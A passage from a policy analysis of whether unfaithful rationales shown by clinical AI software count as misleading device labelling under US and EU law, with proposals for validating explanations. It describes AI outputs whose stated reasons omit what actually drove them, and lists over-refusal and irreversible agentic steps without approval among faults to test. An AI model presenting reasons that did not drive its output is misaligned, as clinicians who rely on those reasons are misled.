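| A doctor examines the patient and treats the score as one finding among several | Probably not |

The more staff rely on the software, the stronger the patient's claim to an explanation. When staff rely on it only partly, a court would want to know how often they overrule it and how long they spend on each case. Hospitals have a reason not to keep records of this if they worry the records would show heavy reliance.

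The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" in cases of automated decision-making, which leaves room to argue for a wider duty, and the 2025 ruling doesn't settle the question. Where the duty applies, it would normally fall on the hospital, which would have to get the information from a manufacturer that may never have tested what causes the output.

### What applies when

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards and the bodies needed to apply them weren't ready. These are the dates that matter for clinical software:

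| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside device law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicate requirements it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules, including Articles 13 and 14, start for medical devices |
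| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A company that sells one unit of a product model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A heatmap tool could stay exempt for years. A product built on a language model may lose the exemption sooner, since companies often replace the underlying language model, but the amendment doesn't say whether that counts as a significant change. The 2030 deadline could also apply where a public hospital counts as a public authority.

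The Commission could cut back Articles 13 and 14 for devices before they apply. The amendment requires it to specify where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that makers don't have to satisfy the same requirement twice. The cuts must not reduce the overall level of protection, and Parliament or the Council, which represents member states, can block them. The case for cutting the requirements on explanations is weak. Device law already requires clear instructions, but it has no equivalent of the provision on automation bias, and MDCG acknowledges that device law doesn't explicitly address the risks specific to AI.

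A separate reform of device law could change more. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. MedTech Europe (2026), the medical technology industry's trade association, supports putting the AI requirements into device law, and in June 2026 it described the reform as still under way.

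Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament tried to use the AI Act amendment to move all such products to their own laws, but the final text did this only for machinery. The Commission now has to write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules. If lawmakers treat medical devices the same way, whether doctors get any help interpreting outputs will depend on how closely the device rules follow Articles 13 and 14.

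Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes and provided more time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. For explanations, the bigger problem is that the requirement is vague, and the delay gives regulators a chance to clarify it.

Standards would be the natural place to do that, since a manufacturer that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). So a manufacturer can't yet point to an official standard for Article 13 or 14. It can consult MDCG's guidance or the guideline on human oversight from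 AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but neither creates a presumption of compliance.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the MHRA regulates AI devices mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain no specific rule on AI explanations. A manufacturer has to show that its device is safe and performs as intended, but not necessarily that its explanations are faithful. The MHRA's 2022 plan for software and AI included work on interpretability, called Project Glass Box, and the regulator later co-published the nonbinding transparency principles. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. In Northern Ireland, EU device law still applies.

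## Should an unfaithful rationale count as misleading labelling?

An unfaithful rationale should count as misleading labelling when the maker presents it as the reason for the output. US law probably supports this already if the product is a device and the claim appears in a manual or on a website. It is less clear whether a sentence that the software generates for a single patient is labelling. No enforcement action in the United States or Europe appears to have been based on an unfaithful rationale, so these arguments are untested.

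The hypothetical embolism alert is a good test case because it would very probably count as a device. It warned of a likely clot "because of recent surgery and a fast heart rate", but its estimate depended mostly on a scan order missing from the rationale.

### Is the text on the screen labelling?

FDA's *Device Labeling*, a page of advice for manufacturers, gives the statutory definition of labelling, which covers all labels and other written, printed or graphic matter on an article or its packaging, or "accompanying such article". A rationale on a screen is clearly written matter, but it could be part of what the device does rather than something that accompanies it.

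The leading case on "accompanying" is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kordel v. United States* (1948). Kordel sold health foods, apparently mixtures of vitamins, minerals and herbs, and supplied shops with pamphlets about their benefits. The government charged him with 20 counts of introducing misbranded drugs into commerce. In 13 of those counts, he had sent the pamphlets separately from the products, once a year and a half later. The main issue was whether pamphlets sent separately still "accompanied" the products.

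The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Kordel's conviction. It held that one thing accompanies another when it "supplements or explains it", as a committee's report accompanies a bill in Congress. The two don't have to travel together, because the test is how the text relates to the product. Four justices dissented. They accepted this reading of labelling but objected that the products weren't yet misbranded when Kordel shipped them, so the government had charged him with the wrong offence. In a companion case, the Court applied the same reasoning to medical machines whose leaflets had travelled separately.

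By this test, the rationale looks like labelling, since it explains the device's estimate. The text's electronic form doesn't matter. The U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices* lets makers supply the required labelling for many professional devices solely in electronic form, and *Marketing Medical Devices* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, counts websites, videos and mobile apps as labelling if they supplement the device.

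The maker could reply that the rationale is output rather than labelling. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is faulty, but nobody would call its "39°C" reading a misleading label. The FDA often writes as if output and labelling were separate. Its decision-support guidance recommends putting certain information in "the software or labeling". Its 2025 draft on AI devices suggests that makers communicate risks through on-screen information "in addition to device labeling", and it lists heatmaps among the features a user might switch on or off. But neither document was meant to settle this question, and the draft also treats labelling as part of the user interface.

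The maker could also argue that the sentence about surgery and heart rate isn't labelling because it didn't exist when the company sold the software. It appeared months later, for a patient the company didn't know about. The dissenters in *Kordel* made a similar complaint, but the majority accepted a long delay where the products and pamphlets were parts of one sales programme.

### The draft on drug makers' software

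The FDA has taken the broader view in one area, software that drug companies distribute for use with their prescription drugs. Its draft guidance (FDA, 2023) treats whatever this software presents to a patient or health professional as drug labelling, including screen displays, "whether static or dynamic", and sounds. The draft covers output that "supplements, explains, or [is] otherwise textually related to" a drug, which is close to the wording of *Kordel*.

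This only partly supports the argument that generated text can be labelling. FDA's page for the draft, *Regulatory Considerations for Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (2023), marks it as not for implementation. The draft excludes developers with no connection to the drug company, and the 2026 decision-support guidance does not cover drug companies' labelling. AgencyIQ's *Following a 2018 draft framework, FDA unveils long-awaited PDURS draft guidance* reports that some commenters also objected to the reasoning, arguing that the FDA was calling output labelling merely because it accompanies a drug, and might be exceeding its authority.

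The draft is also limited to claims about the drug rather than the software. Suppose the maker of dapagliflozin supplied the hypothetical diabetes tool, which recommended the drug "because she has chronic kidney disease". The FDA would want to know whether dapagliflozin suits patients with kidney disease. It does, so the statement would probably pass, even though the recommendation actually depended on another doctor's letter.

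The draft's procedures would also be hard to apply to language models. A company would have to submit promotional output to the FDA when first distributing it and again when the output changes. A company could manage this for an app that shows how often a patient used an inhaler, one of the draft's examples, but it is hard to see how it could do so for software that writes a new paragraph for every patient.

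### Fixed words and generated words

A regulator may not need to decide whether generated text counts as labelling, because the company usually writes part of the rationale itself. The software generates "recent surgery and a fast heart rate" for one patient, but the company wrote the heading above it, such as "Why the model raised this alert", which every user sees. The manual and the website probably repeat the claim.

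| Text | Is it device labelling? |
|---|---|
| A manual that says each alert shows the factors behind the estimate | Yes |
| The same claim on the product's website | Very probably |
| The heading "Why the model raised this alert" on every screen | Probably |
| "Recent surgery and a fast heart rate", generated for one patient | Unsettled |

The heading resembles Kordel's pamphlets much more than the generated words do. The company chose it, shipped it with the software and uses it to tell doctors what the list means. If tests show that the listed factors usually have little effect on the estimate, the heading is false for most patients, and a regulator can say so without deciding whether each generated list counts as labelling.

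### Is it false or misleading?

FDA's *Labeling Requirements* sets out the two relevant provisions. Under section 502(a), a device is misbranded if its labelling is "false or misleading in any particular". Section 201(n) explains how to judge whether labelling is misleading. A court must consider what the labelling states or suggests, and also how far it fails to reveal facts that are material in either of two ways:

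- in light of what the labelling states or suggests
- with respect to the consequences of using the device as the labelling prescribes, or as people usually use it.

An FDA regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *Failure to reveal material facts*, is blunter. It deems labelling misleading if it omits such facts.

A statement can therefore mislead even if every word in it is true. In advice from 2008, the FDA warned that ambiguity, misdirection or silence could create a false impression. The agency's current page doesn't repeat that passage, but the statute itself covers suggestion and omission. Epstein Becker Green's *What Advertising and Promotion Requirements Apply* (2024), a law firm's training slides, lists half-truths among its examples of misleading labelling.

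If the embolism rationale is labelling, it is a half-truth. The patient did have surgery and her heart rate was 115, but giving these facts as the reason for the estimate is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. The missing scan order is material in both ways. It contradicts the suggestion that surgery and heart rate explain the estimate, and leaving it out leads the second doctor to count her colleague's suspicion twice.

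The company's good faith wouldn't be a complete defence. The Court upheld Kordel's conviction even though the government didn't allege that he intended to defraud anyone. Such intent would only have raised the maximum penalty from one year in prison to three. The independent-review test for non-device CDS, by contrast, depends on what the software's maker intends.

FDA clearance wouldn't be a complete defence either. Morgan Lewis notes that the agency generally doesn't approve the wording of device labelling in advance, except for the highest-risk class and for "restricted" devices, whose sale or use the FDA limits. A company's communications can be false or misleading even when they are consistent with FDA-required labelling.

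### The European test

Article 7 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation avoids much of the argument over whether a rationale counts as labelling, because it covers more than labelling. It bans misleading text, names and pictures in labelling, instructions for use and advertising, and when a company makes a device available or puts it into service. A maker could still argue that this list excludes text generated later, while a doctor is using the device. But the ban clearly covers what the maker says about the rationales when it supplies the software.

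The European test is also narrower in that it covers only text that could mislead the user or patient about the device's intended purpose, safety or performance. Article 7 lists ways of doing this, and two of them fit an unfaithful rationale: ascribing to the device a function it doesn't have, and failing to tell the user about a likely risk of using the device as intended.

If the maker advertises that the alert "shows you why", and it doesn't, the maker has claimed a function that the device lacks. The maker might reply that the regulation defines performance as achieving the stated intended purpose, which here is only to estimate the chance of a clot. That reply is weaker if the instructions tell doctors to use the displayed reasons to check the estimate. The risk that doctors will count a colleague's suspicion twice is also a safety matter, whatever the stated purpose.

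### What if the software isn't a device?

US misbranding law doesn't cover software that isn't a device. If the "basis" that doctors must be able to review means only supporting evidence, a tool with an unfaithful rationale can fall outside device regulation and therefore outside misbranding law.

Consumer-protection law fills part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a handbook from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, explains that the FTC also polices misleading promotion of devices.

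Dunnigan (2021), an attorney at an industry body that reviews advertisements, says in *Avoid Misleading Messages When Advertising Medical Devices* that marketers are responsible for every message their advertising reasonably conveys, not just for its express claims. An advertisement that shows a doctor reading a list under the words "See inside the AI" conveys that the list reports what the AI used, even if the advertisement never states it.

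### The Pieces Technologies settlement

The closest case so far concerned accuracy claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement of allegations that the company had made false and misleading statements about its products (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

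The statements were about hallucinations, meaning incorrect or misleading outputs. Pieces put its rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. If the rate applied to each summary, fewer than about 54 of them should have contained a severe hallucination. A hospital couldn't judge that claim without knowing what counted as severe and how the company had looked for errors.

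The attorney general's office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the state relied on its general law against deceptive trade practices. Under the agreement, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or hire an outside auditor to substantiate them. At least four Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*.

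Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It told the HIPAA Journal that the hallucination rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement. The agreement lasts five years unless the state agrees to end it sooner. The company also stressed that it had signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive.

The case shows that a state can challenge what a clinical AI company tells hospitals without first deciding whether the product is a medical device. The same approach could work against a brochure that says "our AI shows its actual reasoning". But the agreement set no legal precedent and did not concern explanations. A published error rate is also easier to challenge, because the company has committed to a number. Consumer-protection law probably fits sales claims better than the rationale on a doctor's screen, which appears after the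 hospital has bought the product.

### Why it should count

"The model concluded this because of X" is a factual claim about a product, and it can be false even when X is true and medically relevant. A glucose meter, for example, might display "measured from this drop of blood" but sometimes repeat the previous reading. If the patient's glucose hasn't changed, the number will be right but the statement will still be false, and when her glucose next falls, the meter may show the old, higher reading.

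Clinicians also have reason to rely on the claim, since regulators count on them to check the output, and they can't tell whether the claim is true by reading it.

The maker can find this out much more easily, since it can rerun the software on thousands of records with facts deleted. Health care providers have made a similar argument about generative AI in general. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in shifting liability away from their members, but they are right that the makers can run the tests.

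### Can't a doctor just judge the reason on its merits?

One objection is that it doesn't matter where a medically sound reason came from. A doctor who has confirmed the patient's kidney disease and checked the guideline can prescribe dapagliflozin in good conscience, and the patient gets the right treatment.

This is a good reason to let companies display sound reasons that didn't drive the output, but not to let them claim that those reasons did. The doctor loses nothing if the heading reads "Evidence for this option" instead of "Why the model chose this", and she may benefit, because she will no longer assume that checking the kidney disease also checks the model.

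### Don't doctors misreport their own reasons?

People are often wrong about why they made a choice. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed a series of experiments showing this. In one, shoppers said which of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

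Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using general beliefs about what would be a sensible reason. A doctor who diagnoses an embolism may likewise cite the patient's heart rate when a colleague's remark was what influenced her. Nobody accuses her of misbranding, so holding software to a higher standard may seem unfair.

The comparison with a doctor is a fair warning against requiring software to explain its outputs perfectly. But a doctor isn't a product that hospitals buy because its manual promises accurate accounts of its reasoning. Her colleagues can question her, and they know from experience that people rationalise. The influences she leaves out of her explanations also affect only her own patients, while a widely sold model can repeat the same omission in hundreds of hospitals.

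Most importantly, software is easier to test than a doctor. An engineer can remove the scan order from the embolism alert's input and rerun the same case in a few seconds, whereas nobody can make a doctor forget the order and diagnose the patient again. Because the maker can check the software's stated reasons so easily, it makes sense to expect them to be more accurate than a doctor's.

### Where would regulators draw the line?

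There is no accepted threshold for how faithful a rationale must be. Every short explanation leaves something out, and different tests give different scores. The phrase "false or misleading in any particular" seems to mean that omitting a single factor would make a rationale misleading, a standard no language model could meet.

For omissions, however, the legal test is whether the missing fact is material. A rationale that omits a factor worth one percentage point wouldn't be materially misleading. The embolism alert omits a factor that lowers the estimate by 55 points when deleted, and names two that together lower it by 3. A regulator can recognise that as misleading without a precise threshold, just as a court can find that someone drove dangerously without fixing the speed at which danger begins.

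The difficult cases are in between. In the gout example, the diagnosis stayed the same when an engineer deleted either the uric acid result or the diuretic, but changed when both were deleted. A company that listed both as reasons would have a good defence. Misbranding is also a crime, and the Court warned in *Kordel* against stretching a criminal statute to cover what it doesn't plainly include. Regulators should therefore save prosecution for clear cases and deal with the rest through guidance.

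### Would companies stop showing reasons?

If an unfaithful rationale counted as misleading labelling, a cautious company might stop giving rationales. Most regulated US devices are not required to explain each output, so the company could remove the list of reasons and display only "80%". Some clinicians would be worse off, such as the non-specialists who read X-rays more accurately when correct advice came with a mark showing where to look.

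This is the most serious practical objection, but the incentive to remove explanations is weaker for non-device CDS, because a company that removes the basis for its recommendations loses the exclusion from device regulation. Makers of regulated devices could usually relabel an explanation instead of deleting it. For example, a mark on an X-ray is useful because it directs the doctor's eye to a lesion, and it can still do that under the heading "Area to review", which doesn't imply that the model relied on that area.

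Some companies would still remove useful information. A regulator could reduce this by stating which wordings it considers acceptable, so companies don't have to guess.

### Three ways to word the same rationale

The embolism alert could present "recent surgery and a fast heart rate" in several ways:

| Wording | What it claims | Is this true of the alert? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model's reasoning" | These facts produced the estimate | No |
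| "Factors that support this recommendation" | These facts are in the record and are medical grounds for suspecting a clot | Yes |
| "Generated summary; may not reflect how the result was produced" | The text may or may not describe what the software did | Yes |

"The model's reasoning" is the only label for a rationale that a regulator could call simply false. A company should use that label only if tests show that the facts listed in the rationale largely determine the output.

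The label "Factors that support this recommendation" is the best default because the doctor can check for herself whether it is true. It can still mislead, because some readers will take "support" to mean that the model relied on these factors. The design of the screen could make this worse. If the software shows "surgery 60%, heart rate 40%", the doctor will assume that somebody measured how much each factor contributed.

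It also doesn't deal with the omission. A company that knows how much the estimate depends on the scan order should say so, which it can do in one line, such as "This estimate is much higher because someone has already ordered a CT scan." The doctor would then know that the estimate partly reflected her colleague's suspicion.

The label "Generated summary; may not reflect how the result was produced" discloses the uncertainty, but a busy reader may assume that "summary" means a summary of the model's reasoning, which the rest of the label disclaims. "May not" can also understate what the company knows. If its own tests show that deleting the stated reasons rarely changes the result, the accurate wording is "usually does not".

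### Does a disclaimer cure the problem?

A disclaimer can clarify an ambiguous statement, but it can't make a false one true. If the screen shows "Why the model raised this alert" and the warning that the reasons may not be the real ones is on page 40 of the manual, most doctors will see only the screen. According to Epstein Becker Green's slides on a 2009 FDA proposal about how companies present risks and benefits, the manner of presentation determines the net impression. Section 502(c) requires legally mandated wording to be prominent enough that an ordinary person is likely to read and understand it under customary conditions of use. It applies only to such wording, but the standard is sensible for disclaimers in general. Under it, a tired doctor in a crowded emergency department would have to be likely to read and understand the disclaimer for this alert.

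Even a prominent disclaimer corrects only the claim about where the reasons came from. The second doctor would know that surgery and heart rate may not have driven the estimate, but she still wouldn't know that the scan order did. She might reasonably stop using the reasons to check the software, which would leave nothing on the screen to help her find its errors.

Disclaimers are also easy to add, so companies may put the same one on every product. A points-based calculator whose rationale is exactly faithful would then carry the same warning as a language model whose rationale has little to do with how it reached its output, and doctors would learn to ignore the warning. A regulator should accept a disclaimer when a company has tested its rationales and can't show that they are faithful, but not in place of testing.

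### What regulators have acted on so far

The law clearly prohibits false or misleading labelling for devices, including labelling that omits material facts, and it does not exempt statements about how an AI model works. It is still unsettled whether generated on-screen text counts as labelling. The FDA's position on drug companies' software is still a draft, and the providers' demand that developers be held accountable is only a proposal.

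Nobody has brought a case over an unfaithful rationale, probably because the FDA generally doesn't review the wording in advance, doctors can't detect the fault by reading, and the company usually holds the evidence. A case would be easiest to bring if a company advertised that its software showed its real reasoning while its own tests showed otherwise. An employee could reveal such tests. Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, warned drug companies that treating software output as labelling could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act. The Act penalises false claims for federal money and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf.

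The FDA might also act against an unfaithful rationale without proving that any statement was misleading. A device is misbranded if its maker hasn't obtained a required 510(k) clearance. If the FDA decided that the diabetes tool's displayed reasons didn't let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, the tool would be a device, and selling it without any required clearance would be misbranding. The agency is used to bringing such cases. RAPS's *FDA admonishes companies for marketing unauthorized products, making misleading claims* describes two recent warning letters about devices marketed without authorisation, one for eyelid cleaning and one for infection control.

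## What validation should regulators require for explanations?

Regulators should require companies to provide evidence for whatever they claim about their products' explanations. If a company says its software shows the key factors behind a recommendation, it should have to show that those factors affect the recommendation. If it says its explanations help doctors catch errors, it should have to show that doctors catch more of them. Neither US nor EU rules expressly require this today. The FDA is considering how to test generative AI devices, but its ideas so far don't include checking whether a stated reason matches what caused the output.

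### The FDA's ideas for testing generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that use AI to produce new content, such as text. The agency stresses that the paper isn't draft guidance, doesn't set out what evidence companies will need, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. The main guidance documents took several years to appear after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

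The FDA's discussion paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, to pushing the user towards a particular action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how bad it would be to rely on an incorrect output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone whether chest pain needs emergency care is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the risk.

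The higher the risk, the more evidence the FDA might expect. It would come first from benchmarking, which means running the finished product through large numbers of test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that these tests could cover:

| Element | Faults that testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sending patients for urgent care too late, too rarely or too often |
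| Staying within scope | Drifting outside the permitted role, or refusing too much |
| Calibration and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Mistakes about guidelines, drug interactions or special groups of patients |
| Information gathering | Missing questions, or settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Wrong doses or unit conversions, or overlooking implausible values |
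| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, and automation bias |
| Robustness | Different answers on repeated runs, or when someone rewords or reorders the input |
| Subgroup performance | Worse results for some populations, dialects or levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct (carrying out tasks in several steps) | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, or irreversible steps without human approval |

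Benchmarks can miss problems that appear only in real use, so the FDA adds what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

1. testing the software on past patients' data
2. "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on current patients but the people treating them don't see its output
3. consultations with actors trained to play patients
4. clinicians' assessments of the software's output on real cases
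5. a prospective study, which follows patients as clinicians use the software and may be a randomised trial.

The FDA says not every product would need a prospective study. After launch, companies might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance.

### What the FDA's tests would miss

None of the ten elements, as Innolitics lists them, tests whether a stated reason matches what drove the output. The hypothetical embolism alert could do well on all of them. It could report 80% on every run, cite "recent surgery and a fast heart rate" in plain language, include no made-up facts and recommend the right scan. Its explanation could still leave out that the estimate depended on a colleague's order.

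Robustness testing comes closest to checking whether the output depends on the stated reasons. At present it is meant only to confirm that harmless changes to the input do not affect the output. Testers would already be rerunning the product on altered inputs, so they could add a faithfulness test by deleting the facts that a rationale cites and checking that the output changes.

Clinical confirmation wouldn't reliably catch unfaithful explanations either. In shadow deployment, nobody treating the patient sees the reasons, so the test can't show whether they would mislead anyone. Clinicians who assess outputs can judge whether a reason is medically sound, but not whether the software relied on it. A prospective study could detect harm from misleading reasons, but only if the software made enough mistakes during the study.

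FDA advisers on generative AI had earlier recommended that companies report how repeatable their software's results are, its error and hallucination rates, and its performance under stress. These measures are useful, but they also assess the output rather than whether the software's explanation of it is true.

### What the comments add

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk. The provider groups demanded that makers answer for safety and performance, and a duty to test explanations would fit that demand.

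In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, objects to testing software for general "competency", as if it were a junior doctor. It prefers testing each task the product is supposed to perform. This approach suits explanations well, because if a company sells a product partly on the promise that it shows its reasons, showing them correctly is one of the product's tasks.

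The Chamber also wants the risk assessment to take into account any qualified person who reviews an output before it affects treatment. That is reasonable if the review works. A company that gets a lower risk rating because doctors will check the displayed reasons should have to show that doctors can find errors that way.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies a more basic gap. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from written requirements for the product, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for generative AI. Nobody can set a pass mark for an explanation until the company has said what the explanation is for. A list of reasons might be meant to report what the model used, to help the doctor justify a prescription, or to point her to part of an image, and each purpose needs a different test.

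### Would it be better to test only performance?

Some researchers think regulators should pay less attention to explanations and more to whether the software works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods can't reassure a doctor about the result for an individual patient. A heatmap marks the areas of an image that the model treated as important, but the doctor has to guess what was important about them, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The paper recommends rigorous validation instead, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere.

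Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They argue that explanations produced after the fact by a second model that approximates the first give users a false sense of understanding and do little for accountability. They want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, including how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to put more weight on clinical trials for riskier devices.

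Later evidence has mostly supported this scepticism. Heatmaps didn't identify false alarms in Chapagai and colleagues' study, and explanations didn't restore the accuracy that clinicians lost to a biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Regulators also approve drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands if trials show that they work. It would be perverse to keep a life-saving sepsis alert off the market because its maker couldn't explain each score. FDA staff disagree about how much a lack of explanation matters in applications for drugs and biological products. Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?* reports that some officials could accept a model that nobody can fully explain, while the agency's chief medical officer worried because reviewers like to redo an applicant's analyses.

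Regulators shouldn't require every product to provide explanations, and they shouldn't let a company make up for poor accuracy with good explanations. But these arguments against relying on explanations don't justify leaving a false one on the screen, because companies display reasons whether or not regulators ask for them, and doctors read them.

Testing only performance also does nothing to protect patients whose clinicians use non-device CDS, which the FDA doesn't review before sale. If the FDA no longer considered whether the displayed basis for a recommendation was real, it would need another way to protect those patients.

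### Testing the doctor and the software together

Another approach is to measure how well doctors perform when using the software, since that is what affects patients. This measure counts the harm from a misleading explanation even if nobody has noticed that it is unfaithful. It also counts any benefit from an unfaithful explanation, such as a mark on an X-ray that happens to direct the doctor to the right spot.

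Good software rarely makes mistakes, so it is hard to measure how explanations affect doctors' ability to catch them. If a product is right 95% of the time, a study of 400 decisions will include only about 20 cases of wrong advice. Suppose doctors miss ten of those errors when they see the advice alone, and adding an explanation makes them miss two more. That difference would be indistinguishable from chance in the study, but the same effect could harm many patients across a large hospital system.

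A team test also reveals little about why a result was bad, and it applies only to the version of the product and the group of doctors tested. A test that deletes the stated reasons can't show what doctors will do, but a company can run it on every version to find out which reasons are false.

Regulators should require performance evidence for every regulated product. They should also require team testing for products whose safety depends on a doctor's review, and evidence of faithfulness for any product that claims to show its reasoning.

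### Matching the test to the claim

A regulator could put this into practice by asking what the company says about the reasons it displays:

| What the company claims | What it should have to show |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the screen shows only a score | The score is accurate |
| "Evidence for this option" | The facts are in the record and would justify the option |
| "Based on this guideline" | The guideline exists, is current, applies to the patient and affects the recommendation |
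| "Key factors in this result" | Deleting or editing those factors changes the result, and no omitted factor matters more |
| "Helps you catch errors" | Clinicians catch more planted errors with the reasons than without them |

The requirements are cumulative, so a product that displays key factors and promises to help doctors catch errors would need to pass both tests and show that its output is accurate. If the product failed a test, the company could still sell it with a more modest claim, rather than having to perfect the explanations or remove them.

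For regulated devices, the FDA could ask for the results during premarket review. Non-device CDS does not go through that review, but the FDA could recommend in guidance that companies keep the results on file and give them to hospitals. In Europe, notified bodies could ask for the same evidence when a manufacturer relies on displayed reasons to support human oversight.

#### Cited sources

Checking a citation starts with reading the source. Suppose the hypothetical diabetes tool recommends dapagliflozin for a patient and links to a guideline. A reviewer should confirm that the guideline exists, that it is the current version, and that the linked passage covers patients like this one. The reviewer should also read past the linked passage, since the next paragraph may exclude patients with very poor kidney function.

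It would help if reviewers read the passage and wrote down which drug it supported before they saw the recommendation. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who had already seen a wrong answer often thought that a citation supported it, and reviewers could make the same mistake.

This is enough if the company claims only that the guideline supports the drug. If it claims that the recommendation is "based on" the guideline, engineers should also run a test copy of the software with the guideline altered to rank a different drug first. If the software still puts dapagliflozin first and cites the altered guideline, it wasn't following the guideline.

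#### Key factors

A claim about key factors needs ablation tests and edited records. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Choose cases at random from the patients the product is meant for, and decide in advance how large a change in the output counts.
2. Run each case several times without changing it, to learn how much the output varies by itself.
3. Delete all the cited factors together, including repeated mentions elsewhere in the record, then delete them one at a time.
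4. As a control, delete a similar amount of information that the rationale doesn't cite.
5. Replace cited factors with realistic alternatives, such as a heart rate of 75 instead of 115, and check whether both the output and the rationale change accordingly.
6. Delete likely hidden influences, such as test orders, referral letters and earlier diagnoses, and see whether any matters more than the cited factors.

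The combined deletion covers cases like the invented gout patient, whose uric acid result and diuretic could replace each other. The edited records matter because a model may behave strangely when information is missing.

Regulators should require companies to set their testing methods in advance, because the way testers remove information can change the result, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen found with heatmaps. According to Innolitics, the FDA already suggests that companies set their methods and pass marks before benchmarking. It also suggests that the people who judge the results be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model, and it would apply the same rule to a language model used as a judge. These principles would work well for explanations too.

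Some companies could avoid much of this testing through design. Innolitics describes an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation and a fixed protocol runs inside. When a fixed protocol makes the decision, the software can display the rule it applied, and the company only has to show that the display is correct. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the sources apparently classify this product differently.

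#### Help with catching errors

Regulators should require a reader study to support any claim that explanations help doctors catch errors. In the study, doctors work through cases with errors planted in some of the software's output. One group sees the output with explanations, and another sees the same output without them.

The study also has to count how often clinicians reject good advice. Suppose they make 1,000 decisions and the software is right in 900 of them:

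| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice caught (out of 100) | 40 | 50 |
| Right advice rejected (out of 900) | 45 | 72 |

In this example, the reasons help clinicians catch ten more errors, but clinicians also reject 27 more correct recommendations. Unless the ten errors were much more serious than the mistaken rejections, patients would be worse off.

Researchers also have to decide how many errors to plant. Clinicians who see an error in every fourth case will soon become suspicious, which makes the explanations look more useful than they would be in a clinic. But realistic error rates require a much larger study. In the earlier example, each group needed 356 decisions on wrong advice. That would take 1,424 decisions per group if a quarter of the advice is wrong, and 7,120 if 5% is. A sensible compromise would be for regulators to accept studies with frequent errors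 but require companies to state the error rate beside the result.

### How to read a score of 86%

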